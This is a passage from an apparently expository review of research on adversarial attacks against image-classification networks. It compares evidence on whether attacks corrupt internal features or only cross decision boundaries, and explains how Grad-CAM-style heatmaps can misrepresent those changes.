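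They sorted the units in this layer by whether their weights count for or against a class. The table shows the average change in activation under BIM for three of the networks.

| Units that count | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the target class | +0.30 | +0.32 | +0.35 |
| Against the target class | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| For the original class | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.16 |
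| Against the original class | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.23 |

Like the other attack, the evolutionary attack mostly added activations that favour the target class or count against the original class, while the activations supporting the original class fell only slightly on average. Neither account fits this neatly, because the network detects something new, as the feature-space account predicts, but still detects much of what was there before.

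The averages can hide larger changes in a few important units, which may be why Xu, Liu and colleagues saw lamp detectors weaken. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes two earlier defences that rely on such concentration by suppressing the channels that carry most of an image's non-robust features.

For comparison, Chitic and colleagues gave the other networks the images designed to fool DenseNet-121. In ResNet-50, 52% of the units that count for the target class rose and 48% fell, versus 73% and 27% under BIM images designed for ResNet-50 itself. The pattern is therefore specific to the attacked network, and adding 8 brightness steps of structured noise isn't enough to produce it.

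Crossing the decision boundary explains the direction of these changes but only part of their size. Any lead for the target's logit is enough to change the network's answer, but a probability of 0.999 requires a lead of at least 6.9 over every other logit. The measurements therefore include movement well beyond the boundary.

Chitic and colleagues also tried a similar analysis on the convolutional layers and got identical results for adversarial and random noise, probably because the method was too crude for those layers. Counting how many activations rise or fall doesn't show whether the changes combine to push the features in a particular direction, and they themselves concluded that the convolutional layers need a more thorough method. Taken at face value, the result supports the decision-space account and conflicts with the growth that Liao and colleagues measured.

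### Directions that different attacks share

Mikriukov and colleagues looked for such combined directions in the differences between attacked and clean activations in a late convolutional layer. One of their two methods was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In ResNet-50, 2.6% of the components accounted for half the variance of BIM's changes, and 23.8% accounted for 90%. They conclude that attacks are built from a few meaningful directions. But clean activations and the effects of random noise may be just as concentrated, so the percentages alone don't show that the concentration is specific to attacks.

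The other method, non-negative matrix factorisation, represents data as sums of a few patterns. Mikriukov and colleagues used it to extract three directions per attack, then moved the clean activations along each direction separately and ran the rest of the network. One or two of the three directions were usually enough to raise the target's probability and lower the original class's, though more slowly than the full change did. The third often strengthened the original class. Because the method only accepts non-negative values, they had to leave out every activation that fell, so these directions describe only increases in activation.

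The directions depended mainly on the target class. Mikriukov and colleagues compared 63 directions from attacks on ResNet-50 aimed at "taxi", covering seven original classes and three attack methods. Within each of two groups of about 20, the directions were very similar, even though each group included attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit.

These shared directions could be taxi features, but a linear head would also produce them. Only averaging and the final linear layer follow this part of ResNet-50, so the most efficient way to raise the taxi logit is to move the activations along the taxi weight vector, which is the same whether the photograph shows a zebra or an orange. The two explanations overlap because training aligns that vector with the features of real taxis. Comparing the shared directions with the activations that real taxi photographs produce would help distinguish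 the two explanations.

### Strong attacks and minimal attacks

In Mikriukov and colleagues' tests, PGD and BIM changed the features most. Both attacks keep raising the loss until they run out of steps, even if the network misclassifies the image after the first step. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and it usually reduced the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images' features much less.

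The Carlini-Wagner attack also changed fewer concepts than BIM did. Mikriukov and colleagues extracted concepts from clean and attacked images separately and matched them by the image regions they highlighted. When they used BIM to make ResNet-18 classify fire trucks as taxis, one concept from the attacked images had no clear counterpart among the original ones and no recognisable meaning. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, every concept still had a counterpart, although the concepts' importance to the network shifted, with a correlation of 0.76 between old and new importance. Using sparse autoencoders, Gorton and Lewis had found a similar contrast between PGD and the weaker, single-step FGSM.

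The clearest recent comparison is a master's thesis by Rezaei (2026), *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*. Rezaei trained two wide residual networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and attacked them with the four attacks in AutoAttack. APGD-CE (untargeted) and APGD-T (targeted) are improved versions of PGD. FAB-T searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary, and Square changes square patches of the image without using gradients. Each attack succeeded on more than 99.7% of images.

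For each layer, Rezaei found the 100 directions in the layer's input to which it responds most weakly, and calculated how much of an image's activation lay along them. The table shows how well this score separated attacked from clean images in the smaller network. A value of 50% is chance, and 100% means every attacked image scored higher than every clean one.

| Layer | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
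|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 94.9% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 7 | 88.7% | 96.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| 28 (final) | 100.0% | 43.0% | 31.1% | 27.7% |

In layers 6 and 7, the two versions of PGD (APGD-CE and APGD-T) left a strong trace and the other two attacks left almost none, even though all four fooled the network nearly every time. Whether a study favoured the feature-space or the decision-space account would therefore depend on whether it used only APGD or only FAB. Overshooting the boundary can't fully explain the difference, because APGD-T left a stronger trace than APGD-CE in both layers even though it generally didn't make the network extremely confident in its wrong answers, as APGD-CE did.

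FAB may have changed the features even where it scored near chance, because the score covers only 100 directions. In the final layer, FAB and Square scored well below 50%, which means their images usually had less activation along the weak directions than clean images did. Reversing the rule would separate them from clean images with scores of about 69% and 72%, so both attacks had changed the features in that layer.

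The trace left by APGD is also hard to interpret. Much of the change that makes the attack detectable lies along the directions in a layer's input that least affect its output, so it may have little to do with why the network predicts the wrong class.

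## Whether the original class can be recovered, and which part must be repaired

How far an attack moves the features doesn't determine how much information they retain about the original photograph. If the attacked features still contain enough information to identify the original class, that supports the decision-space account, because the head misclassified the image even though the information was available. Researchers have tested for this information, and have also repaired networks one part at a time to see which repair makes them robust.

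### Rebuilding the photograph from its features

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, used feature inversion, which starts from a layer's activations φ(x) and searches for an image x̂ that would produce them:

minimise ‖φ(x̂) − φ(x)‖² + R(x̂),

where R penalises images that look unnatural. They inverted several layers of VGG-16, for a clean photograph and for a copy attacked with PGD towards the class the network considered least likely. The two reconstructions looked remarkably similar. A late layer of Inception-V3 gave the same result.

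A good reconstruction shows that the layer still holds information about the original object, but not that a classifier could use it. The attacked photograph looks almost exactly like the clean one, so a perfect inversion would show the original object even if the attack had badly distorted the features.

For comparison, Ganeshan and colleagues built the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA), which tries to spoil the activations at every layer. At each position in a layer, they average the clean image's activations across channels. They treat activations above this average as support for the current prediction and try to weaken them, while strengthening the rest. The objective for layer i is

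Lᵢ = log ‖activations that were below average‖₂ − log ‖activations that were above average‖₂.

The clean image determines which activations belong to which group, and the perturbed image supplies their values. The attack raises the sum of Lᵢ over all the network's nonlinearities while keeping the perturbation within an L∞ limit. Like the feature-matching attacks, it uses no logits or class labels, but unlike them, it doesn't need a guide image.

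Suppose a layer has one position and four channels, with clean activations of 9, 5, 1 and 1. Their average is 4, so the first two, which are above average, form the supporting group. The norm of this group is 10.3, the norm of the other group is 1.4, and L is about −2. If the attack changes the activations to 5, 3, 5 and 3, the two norms are equal and L rises to 0. The total activation is still 16, but the pattern that distinguished the image is gone. Not every high activation supports the prediction, and Ganeshan and colleagues present the rule only as a usable approximation.

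Inverting the later layers for an FDA image produced a picture in which the original object was no longer recognisable. An FDA image also looks like the clean photograph to a person, so inversion can fail even when the image is barely altered. This makes the successful inversion of PGD images more meaningful.

### How far the original class falls

The usual measure of an attack is its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. It counts a hound mistaken for a terrier the same as a hound mistaken for a teapot. Ganeshan and colleagues added two measures based on the network's ranking of all the classes:

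- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank that the new top class had before the attack.
- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank of the original top class after the attack.

If "teapot" rises from 400th to first place and "hound" falls from first to third, the NLOR is 400 and the OLNR is 3. The attack has produced an unrelated label, but the network still ranks the correct one near the top.

The table compares FDA with three versions of PGD on ImageNet networks, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness steps. It shows averages over the misclassified images, and ranks are out of 1,000.

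| Attack | ResNet-152: NLOR | ResNet-152: OLNR | Inception-V3: NLOR | Inception-V3: OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the current class | 20.6 | 247.2 | 61.7 | 524.7 |
| PGD, on the margin | 5.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 63.9 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 593.6 | 89.6 | 599.5 | 92.5 |
| FDA | 412.5 | 380.0 | 549.6 | 669.3 |

The margin attack on ResNet-152 fits the decision-space account well. It usually promoted a class that was already near the top, and the original class stayed in the top few per cent. But when PGD pushed Inception-V3 away from the original class, that class fell to an average rank of 525th, slightly below the middle. An ordinary attack can therefore remove nearly all sign of the original class from the logits. Ranks describe only the head's output, though, so the features may still contain the original object even when its class ranks very low.

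### The small gap in Inception-V3

Ganeshan and colleagues also measured the change in the features that feed the final layer, using 1,000 images and a limit of 8 brightness steps. In ResNet-152, the average cosine distance between clean and attacked features was 0.37 to 0.60 for the PGD versions and 0.81 for FDA. In Inception-V3, it was 0.41 to 0.51 for the PGD versions and 0.55 for FDA.

The Inception-V3 figures weaken the claim that ordinary attacks leave the features intact. If the feature vector keeps the same length, a cosine distance of 0.51 means that it moved by 101% of that length, and a distance of 0.55 means 105%. Even the smallest distance, 0.37 in ResNet-152, corresponds to a move of 86%. Ganeshan and colleagues call the features after FDA "highly corrupt", but that description fits the features after the strongest PGD version almost as well. They did not report the distance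 between unrelated photographs for comparison, so it is hard to say whether any of these changes is large.

A second measure, based on how the order of the activations changes, gave similar results. In Inception-V3 it was 19.0 for FDA and between 15.0 and 17.4 for PGD.

The remaining defence of the claim is that cosine distance does not measure what the change does. PGD might add evidence for a new class and leave most of the old evidence in place, while FDA moves the features about as far by removing the old evidence. Testing this requires a task other than classification.

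### What captioning and style transfer can still use

Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning network, encodes images with a copy of Inception-V3 fine-tuned for two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues made perturbations with the original Inception-V3 and gave the perturbed images to the captioner. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations they mention. They then repeated the test with perturbations made using the captioner's own network.

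| Input | CIDEr, original Inception-V3 | SPICE, original Inception-V3 | CIDEr, captioner's own network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 103.21 | 18.07 | 94.90 |
| PGD, away from the current class | 47.95 | 9.60 | 31.70 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 47.13 | 9.45 | not reported |
| FDA | 4.90 | 2.04 | 4.14 |
| White noise only | 2.84 | 1.00 | 2.84 |

The captions were hardly better than captions for pure noise after FDA but kept almost half their CIDEr score after PGD, even though the two attacks had moved Inception-V3's features almost equally far. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters and that some of the original content survives an ordinary attack.

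The captions also lost more than half their score, so the damage wasn't confined to the classifier's head. Part of the remaining score may reflect poor transfer, since the captioner's encoder was no longer the network that PGD had attacked. When PGD attacked the captioner's own network, only a third of the clean score remained. FDA did more damage than an attack designed for captioning, which left a CIDEr score of 10.80.

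The style-transfer test supports the same conclusion, but its only evidence is example pictures. Style transfer uses a network's features to combine the content of one image with the style of another. Using PGD images as the content image caused no visible loss of quality, while using FDA images badly damaged the results. FDA could also attack a network that performs style transfer in a single pass, which does not produce the class scores that ordinary PGD needs.

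### Reading the class from earlier layers

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the class from one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. It tests whether a simple head could still recover the original class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, added probes throughout a ResNet-152 they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, then attacked the network's final output on 128 images with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

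The attack only slightly reduced the probes' accuracy until the very last layers. The average probability of the target class also rose only in those layers. When the network misclassified a dog as a car, most of the probes still classified it as a dog.

This seems to contradict the nearest-neighbour test on VGG-16, in which attacked digits resembled the wrong class halfway through the network. The datasets, attacks and tests all differ. A nearest-neighbour search measures every change in the activations, while changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its output. An attack could therefore move the features a long way without stopping a probe from recovering the original class.

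For a typical attack on the network's output, the probe results support the decision-space account as long as the encoder ends before the last layers. They don't show that the earlier layers are hard to fool. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a probe directly, its accuracy fell to zero, whether it read an early, middle or late layer. The original class can still be recovered from the middle layers after an attack on the output because such an attack can succeed without hiding the class there.

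A probe's failure doesn't prove that the class information is gone. Attacks on middle layers fooled the probe but mostly left the late layers' predictions correct. Since the late layers get their information from the middle layers, the class must still have been present in the attacked activations.

If different layers fail under different attacks, combining their answers might repair the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a voting rule for this called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that CrossMax first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's top class scores zero, then subtracts from each class the highest score any layer gives that class. The final score for a class is its third-highest score across the layers, so one badly fooled layer can't determine the answer by itself. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's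 test, this ensemble kept some accuracy at a perturbation limit of 5/255, while the last layer alone fell to zero accuracy at around 3/255.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) tested the idea with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, FGSM reduced accuracy to about 25%, and PGD aimed at the final or intermediate layers reduced it to nearly zero. When training combined noise, shuffled image resolutions and light adversarial training with FGSM, PGD reduced accuracy only slightly. Jabary concluded that combining layers helps but is not enough without adversarial training.

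PGD was generally ineffective when Jabary used it to attack the ensemble directly, but this does not establish that the ensemble is robust. A successful search for the ensemble's weakest point should do at least as well as an attack on one of its layers, so the voting rule may have given PGD unhelpful gradients.

### Restoring some of the clean activations

Another way to locate a failure is to replace attacked activations with clean ones. Replacing all of them at a complete cut always restores the original output, whether the attack changed the features slightly or beyond recognition, so only partial replacement can help distinguish between the two accounts.

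Whether a partial repair recovers the original class also depends on how far the attack has pushed the image past the decision boundary. Suppose a linear head gives a clean image a margin of 5 for its original class. A minimal attack lowers the margin to −1, a total change of 6. Restoring features that account for just over a sixth of that change recovers the original class. A stronger attack lowers the margin to −15, a total change of 20, so the repair must undo more than three quarters of it.

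Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the experiment in reverse. They started with the clean activations of a network's first convolutional layer, replaced selected channels with their attacked versions, and passed the mixture through the remaining layers:

φ_mixed = m · φ(x) + (1 − m) · φ(x + δ),

where m is 1 for channels that stay clean and 0 for those they replace. They used only images that the network had classified correctly.

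In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, this layer has 16 channels, which gives 560 groups of three. Under Auto-PGD, an automated version of PGD, replacing the most harmful group cut accuracy by 98 percentage points, but replacing most other groups had little effect. Replacing a single channel cut accuracy by at most 19 points. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing some groups of four channels, out of 32, cut accuracy by more than 50 points.

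Coppola and Lee also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's predicted labels. With these attacks, unlike the first, accuracy collapsed only when they replaced almost all 16 channels. But the groups of channels that changed the logits most were largely the same under all three attacks.

These results also cover restoration, because replacing 13 clean channels with attacked ones gives the same mixture as restoring three clean channels in an attacked image. Coppola and Lee tried groups of every size on the CIFAR-10 network, so restoring a modest share of the channels should recover most images after a Carlini-Wagner or HopSkipJump attack. After Auto-PGD, restoring 13 channels can fail if the three most harmful ones remain. This difference would arise if the first two attacks stop just past the decision boundary and Auto-PGD goes well beyond it.

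The experiment shows that later layers can turn a disturbance in a few early channels into a wrong answer. It doesn't decide between the two accounts, because a cut after the first layer leaves almost the whole network in the "head". Channels with larger filter weights tended to be more harmful, and Coppola and Lee suggest this is because larger weights amplify the perturbation. But larger weights would also amplify the clean signal, and the normalisation step that usually follows this layer in a ResNet would cancel the difference in scale.

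### Replacing the head

Retraining the head and the encoder separately can test which one needs a lasting repair. If the features are sound but the boundary is badly placed, a better head on the same encoder should make the network robust. If the encoder is at fault, a new head should make little difference, but a repaired encoder should make the network robust even with an ordinary head.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, took adversarially trained networks and retrained their last layers on clean images. This did not reduce robustness, and retraining only the final block raised it slightly. Robustness dropped suddenly once they also retrained enough of the earlier blocks.

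They also kept whole encoders fixed and trained new linear heads on clean images. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD. The L∞ limit was 8 brightness steps for the CIFAR encoders and 5 for the ImageNet ones.

| Encoder's training data | New head's task | Ordinary encoder: clean | Ordinary encoder: attacked | Robust encoder: clean | Robust encoder: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
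| Half the CIFAR-100 classes | Same classes | 80.20% | 0.00% | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% | 88.33% | 22.66% |

Every head had the same kind of training, so the difference under attack must come from the encoder. This only partly supports the feature-space account. On the ImageNet encoder, the new head reached 22.66% under attack, compared with 53.11% for a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained adversarially from start to finish on CIFAR-10. The zeros for ordinary encoders are also weak evidence about whether a better head could help, because those heads were not trained to resist attacks.

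The claim that a new head preserves robustness on the original task rested on very few networks, as Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) pointed out in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*. They repeated the test on more networks, using L2 attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the same perturbation limit in training and testing.

| Head | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 4 |
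|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.30% | 51.44% | 33.38% | 22.85% | 16.26% |
| Retrained on clean images | 67.16% | 46.77% | 20.36% | 8.71% | 4.87% |

At a limit of 3, the new head raised clean accuracy from 59.25% to 67.69% but reduced robustness by more than half. On ImageNet, the robustness of a ResNet-50 trained with the same limit fell less, from 38.94% to 34.53%.

The encoder is identical in each pair, so the difference comes from the head. An adversarially trained encoder still contains useful but fragile combinations of features, which its original head had learned not to use. The new head uses directions with higher gain, along which the attacker can move the features more easily. A robust encoder therefore needs a head that uses its robust directions.

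### Repairing the head or the encoder

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) ran the missing test by adversarially training the head of an ordinary network on its own. They divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, reset some of them, and retrained those on adversarial images while keeping the others fixed.

On CIFAR-10, retraining only the early modules of an ordinary network made it robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test on ResNet-18, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) similarly found that adding adversarial noise to hidden layers during training helped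 more in shallow layers than in deep ones.

Retraining only the later layers did not fail for lack of trainable weights. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained all but the first two modules of an ImageNet ResNet-50, which hold only about 1% of its weights, and robustness was still poor. Retraining only the early layers was not enough on ImageNet either, where the middle modules also played a large part. The fault in these networks is therefore spread over much of the encoder.

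Siddiqui and Breuel also plotted the activations of clean and attacked images in two dimensions. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two groups already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. The attacks had produced unfamiliar features rather than copies of another class's features. In an adversarially trained network, the groups overlapped closely, so the attacks that still succeeded probably turned one kind of natural feature into another. Such plots can exaggerate separation, and these plots have no random-noise baseline.

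These repairs are the strongest evidence for the feature-space account, but the comparison is biased towards the encoder. With the head fixed, an encoder can learn to magnify perturbations less and can also move clean features farther from the boundary, so its success doesn't show whether the encoder or the head was originally at fault.

The failure of the late repair is more informative, because a head can only be robust if the attacker can't give images from different classes the same features. If φ(x + δ) = φ(x′ + δ′) for a car x and a dog x′, every head misclassifies at least one of the two perturbed images. Feature-matching attacks can nearly produce such a match in ordinary networks, so an attacker can respond to a better-placed boundary by pushing the features farther.

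## How Grad-CAM is computed, and what it discards

Retraining parts of a network shows where a repair works, but not what an attack did to the features of a particular photograph. To find that out, many researchers use heatmaps, which colour the image regions credited with supporting a class score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on existing convolutional networks without retraining, but it reduces about a hundred thousand activations to a couple of hundred numbers, and its value as evidence about features depends on what that reduction discards.

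### From a class score to a picture

For VGG-16, the steps are:

1. Choose a class c and a convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues normally use the last one, which has 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells before the final pooling.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the class's logit z_c with respect to every activation in the layer. Write A_k(p) for the activation of channel k at cell p. The gradient ∂z_c/∂A_k(p) is the rate at which the logit rises as that activation increases.
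3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives every channel a single weight: α_k = (1/Z) × (sum over all cells p of ∂z_c/∂A_k(p)).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative values with zero: L_c = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₅₁₂A₅₁₂).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation, and scale it, usually to run from 0 to 1.

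The sum in step 4 discards the most information. At each cell, it reduces 512 activations to one number, so if the weights stay the same, the activations can change in 511 independent directions without affecting that number. Over the whole layer, it reduces 100,352 activations to 196 values. All 50,176 pixels in the enlarged picture come from those 196 values.

Replacing negative values with zero removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues did this because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and without it their error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The step is less helpful for studying attacks, which Chitic and colleagues found add many activations that count against the original class. Grad-CAM sets every cell with a negative total to zero, so the map doesn't show how far below zero the total fell. Selvaraju and colleagues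 also proposed a "counterfactual" version that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that lower the score.

Scaling removes information about strength. If an attack weakened a class's support by 99% in every cell, the scaled map would not change.

### Why the averaging suits the last layer

In some networks, the averaging in step 3 loses nothing. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each final feature map into one number and pass the averages to a single linear layer. If w_k is that layer's weight for channel k, the gradient is w_k/Z at every cell, so averaging doesn't change it. Before step 4 removes the negative values, the cells of the map add up to the class's logit, apart from the linear layer's bias, so the map is an exact breakdown of the logit by location. An older method called class activation mapping (CAM) produces the same breakdown for these networks.

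At earlier layers, the gradient varies from cell to cell. An edge detector in the first layer might respond to both a dog's ear and a fence behind it. A stronger response at the ear could raise the logit for "dog", while a stronger response at the fence could lower it. Grad-CAM gives the channel one weight for the whole image, so it cannot weight the two places differently.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that this can make Grad-CAM highlight places that the network did not use to support the class. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 in two cells and 0 elsewhere on a 2-by-2 grid, and the gradients are 3 at the first active cell, −1 at the second and 0 at the others. The first cell adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both cells equally.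 Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing over the channels:

L_c(p) = sum over all channels k of (∂z_c/∂A_k(p)) × A_k(p).

This gives the correct values of 3 and −1. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is an exact breakdown of the score at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. Neither method has such a guarantee at earlier layers, or in networks with several fully connected layers. VGG-16 has three, so its Grad-CAM maps may be misleading even at the last convolutional layer.

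To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin used photographs of 20 kinds of object to train variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that had no average pooling. The Grad-CAM maps differed from the exact breakdown for every kind. For 16 of the 20 kinds, people who compared the two maps for the ResNet variant more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger. This could affect comparisons between clean and attacked images, because large highlighted areas overlap more easily than small ones.

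Selvaraju and colleagues gave a different reason for using the last convolutional layer: it combines abstract features with some information about location. In their VGG-16 examples, maps from earlier layers located a cat progressively less well. LayerCAM, a later method reviewed in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), keeps the positive gradient at each location instead of averaging, which makes earlier layers more usable.

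### Eigen-CAM and gradient saliency

Eigen-CAM also adds up weighted feature maps, but its weights come from the activations alone. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin arrange a layer's activations in a matrix O, which one can write with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. They then factorise it by singular value decomposition:

O = UΣVᵀ, and L = Ov₁,

where v₁ is the first column of V. This vector is the combination of channels that accounts for the largest share of the layer's squared activations. Each cell's value in the map is the strength of that combination there. Activations that follow any other combination do not appear in the map.

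Eigen-CAM's formula contains no class, logit or gradient, so it produces one map per image, while Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for every class. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also points out this difference.

Gradient saliency is older and works on pixels instead of feature maps. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values, and kept the largest absolute value:

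M(p) = max over the three colours of |∂z_c/∂x(p, colour)|.

The map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. It keeps the size of each gradient and discards the sign, whereas FGSM uses only the sign of the loss gradient.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector, which is the same for every image. Saliency maps for Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression would therefore be identical for clean and attacked digits, even when the attack succeeded.

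### An unchanged map over changed features

Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM maps can also stay the same when an attack succeeds. For example, a tiny network could have two channels on a 2-by-2 grid in its last convolutional layer. The network averages each channel over the four cells and passes the two averages to a linear layer with no bias terms. The weights are (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2, so each logit is the average of one channel.

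Suppose both channels are active only in the top-left cell, and an attack changes their values from (1.1, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.1).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in the top-left cell | (1.1, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.1) |
| Logits | 0.275 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.275 |
| Predicted class | 1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM channel weights for the predicted class | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| Grad-CAM value in the top-left cell | 0.275 | 0.275 |
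| Eigen-CAM value in the top-left cell | 1.487 | 1.487 |

All other cells are zero in both maps. Only the features changed, and the predicted class flipped, but the two maps are identical even before scaling.

In this case the features moved by only 9.5% of their length, which fits the decision-space account. But the maps would also stay identical if the activations changed from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1), which would put the new feature vector at right angles to the old one. An unchanged map therefore does not show that the features are unchanged, because a slight shift and a complete replacement can produce the same pair of maps.

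In another example, Grad-CAM changes while Eigen-CAM stays the same. In the clean image, channel 1 is 10 in the top-left cell and everything else is zero. An attack adds 4 to channel 2 in each of the other three cells. This raises the class 2 logit from 0 to 3 while the class 1 logit stays at 2.5, so the network now predicts class 2. The Grad-CAM map for the predicted class moves from the top-left cell to the other three. The Eigen-CAM map still shows only the top-left cell, because channel 1 has the larger sum of squares (100 against 48), which keeps v₁ at (1, 0).

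Bany Muhammad and Yeasin inferred from this combination that attacks mainly affect the fully connected layers. In the example, though, the convolutional features moved by 69% of their length, and the linear layer summed its inputs correctly. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in VGG-16, but it shows that their inference doesn't follow from the maps alone.

### A changed map with an unchanged decision

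Now suppose the original values of 1.1 and 1.0 move from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one. The average of each channel stays the same, so the logits are still 0.275 and 0.25 and the network still predicts class 1 with the same confidence. But the Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM maps both move to the opposite corner and no longer overlap the old maps, so a change in the map isn't evidence that the network's decision changed.

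Before the averaging, the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0. After it, they are identical.

This example relies on average pooling. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each location, so moving the activations would normally change the logits.

### Why one logit leaves out the rival class

A network's probabilities and decision depend only on the differences between its logits, as Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) stress in *DiffGradCAM*. Grad-CAM normally explains only one logit, so it can highlight a region that raises a competing class's logit just as much.

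Adding a third channel to the first example, with a value of 5 in the bottom-right cell and a weight of 1 for both classes, raises both logits by 1.25 and leaves the margin at 0.025. The Grad-CAM map for class 1 now has a value of 1.25 in the bottom-right cell and 0.275 in the top-left one, which become 1 and 0.22 after scaling. The bottom-right cell is therefore the brightest in the map, even though it has no influence on which class the network predicts.

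In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function of the image to every logit, whatever the function, leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

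Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this on VGG-19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added the same amount to every logit, computing that amount from the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities stayed the same for every image, but in their examples the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps based on the probabilities did not change.

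An adversarial perturbation can't alter a network in this way. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such arbitrary logits either, since gradient maps often highlight sensible regions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps do so because the logits also capture, to some extent, what images of each class look like. The result still means that a logit's map can contain information unrelated to the choice between classes.

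The preference for logits goes back at least to Simonyan and colleagues, who generated images that maximised a class's logit. They avoided probabilities because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall, and they wanted images that showed only the class in question. A single class's logit is useful for finding out what a network associates with "dog", but less useful for explaining why it chose "car" over "dog", which depends on both logits.

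Using the probability brings the rival back in. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability y₁ is

∂y₁/∂A = y₁y₂ (∂z₁/∂A − ∂z₂/∂A),

which is the gradient of the margin multiplied by y₁y₂. The multiplier is 0.25 when the classes are tied but only about 0.0001 when y₁ is 0.9999. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities but make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, because the gradients tend to vanish when the network is very confident. Attacks such as PGD often produce such confidence, so a probability-based map of an attacked image may depend on numbers close to rounding error.

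A better option for attacks is to explain the margin directly. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, replace each channel's weight with

α_k(c) − γ α_k(d),

where c is the class of interest, d is a similar class, and γ sets how much the similar class counts. With γ = 1, this is Grad-CAM for the margin. In the example with three channels, it leaves a value of 0.025 in the top-left cell and removes the bottom-right one. The subtraction has to come before negative values become zero, so subtracting one finished heatmap from another does not give the same result.

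One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a blue grosbeak, whose blue body resembles a grandala's. Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for the two species, both centred on the body. Finer-CAM highlighted the wings, where the species differ. In a test on 525 bird species, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels that each method highlighted most and measured how much more probability the true class lost than the most similar class. Finer-CAM did modestly better, with a difference of 0.192 compared with 0.174 for Grad-CAM. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies the same idea to concepts extracted from a layer, and measures how much each concept contributes to the margin between two classes.

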